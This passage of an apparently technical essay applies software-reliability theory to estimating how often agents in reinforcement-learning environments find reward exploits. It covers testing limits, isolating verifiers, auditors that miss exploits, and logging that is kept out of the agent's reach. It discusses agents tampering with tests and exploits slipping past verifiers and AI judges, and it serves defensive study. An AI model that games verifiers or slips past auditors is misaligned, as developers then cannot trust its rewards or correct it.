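of running for another t hours without failing. The chance of matching the run so far is therefore one half. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. If attempts take the place of hours, 49 failed attacks give an even chance that the next 49 will fail, but only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the next 100,000 will.

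An observer who starts out confident in the software, rather than ignorant about it, can end with a higher estimate of its reliability, but nearly all of that estimate comes from the initial confidence. In the simplest version of their model, the median time to failure after failure-free testing is the observer's initial median plus the length of the test. To reach a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the observer has to start with a median of 999,000 hours.

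Finding and repairing faults during testing doesn't avoid this problem. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. By the same reasoning, a developer who patches a verifier can't simply count earlier attempts that found no exploit as evidence about the patched version.

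Training environments don't need to be as reliable as aircraft. A single rewarded exploit may do little harm if the model can also earn reward honestly or if someone catches the exploit early. The argument shows how much a developer can learn solely from attempts that find no exploit, whatever level of risk is acceptable.

### Evidence other than testing

Littlewood and Strigini accept in principle that developers can have grounds for confidence besides testing, such as their record with similar products, but find that these grounds rarely support strong claims. If a team starts with no knowledge of its method's success rate, and the method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If eight environments went through training without an exploit, the ninth would have a 90 percent chance of doing the same, provided that it resembled the others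 and nobody had overlooked an exploit in them.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) put more weight on the possibility that a program has no faults at all in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argue that good engineering practice is mainly evidence that a program has no faults, not that it has a particular failure rate. The distinction is useful because a program without faults won't fail however long it runs. Suppose a developer gives even odds that a simple, isolated environment has no exploits, and assumes that if it does have one, each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. After 30,000 clean attempts, the probability of no exploits is 95 percent, and it applies to a training run of any length. After 49 clean attempts, it is still about 50 percent.

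They also note that faster computers have made very long tests practical, but that doubts about the test equipment matter more in such tests. The same applies to audits by AI models. If there is a 5 percent chance that the judge can't recognise a certain exploit, a million attempts that it labels clean do not reduce that chance.

Another reply is that developers could use proof, for example by proving that a verifier accepts a list only if it is in order and contains exactly the original items. Such a proof covers every possible submission. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs can contain errors and that they apply to a formal description of a system, which may not match the system itself. Better tools help with errors in the proof, but not with a mismatch or with Saxe's objection about unwritten intentions.

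The most promising approach for training environments is to make an exploit impossible by design. *Design for Validation* recommends building systems so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that engineers can't measure accurately. One such quantity is how often an agent will discover a way to tamper with its tests. If the developer isolates the verifier, they no longer have to estimate this and can check the isolation instead, which is a much smaller job. They still need to test for weaknesses in how the verifier judges answers.

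Designers can also avoid relying on any one component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms. MiMo's developers audited during training, which gave them a second chance to catch what the verifier wrongly rewarded. Suppose a verifier wrongly rewards one attempt in 1,000 and an auditor misses one exploit in ten. If their errors were independent, one attempt in 10,000 would get past both. The real figure is probably higher, because an exploit subtle enough to fool the verifier is also more likely to fool the auditor. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams for the same task likewise fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

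### What developers would need to log

For a growth model, a list of patched exploits with one entry each is not enough. It leaves out the failed attempts, and it makes every exploit look as though it occurred only once, which ruins the Good-Turing estimate. A usable log would contain the following:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Every attempt, including failures, with its task, reward and computing time | Compare discoveries with the effort spent |
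| Model version, prompt, tools and access to the verifier's code | Separate a better attacker from a worse environment |
| First discovery of each mechanism | Fit a growth curve |
| Every later use of each mechanism | Calculate Good-Turing estimates and measure delays in detection |
| Date and content of each patch | Count the attempts made against each version |
| Origin of each exploit: the original environment, a later addition or a patch | Estimate how many exploits each patch adds |
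| Results of replaying old exploits and honest solutions after each patch | Detect failed patches and over-strict ones |
| A second check on a random sample of attempts | Estimate how many exploits the first check missed |

The developers should also decide what counts as one mechanism before they see the results. The log has to be out of the agent's reach. If the records are incomplete, comparing two independent logs might show how much both missed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) examines this approach with synthetic data.

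Even a complete log of one training run would mix two changes, because the model improves while the developers patch. Developers could save a copy of the model early in the run and have it attack each new version of the environment. Any fall in its success rate would be due to the patches. They could also measure the model's improvement separately by having each new version attack an unpatched copy of the environment, without training on the results. A reliability growth model could reasonably describe the first series of success rates, and the second would show how quickly the growth model's forecasts go out of date.
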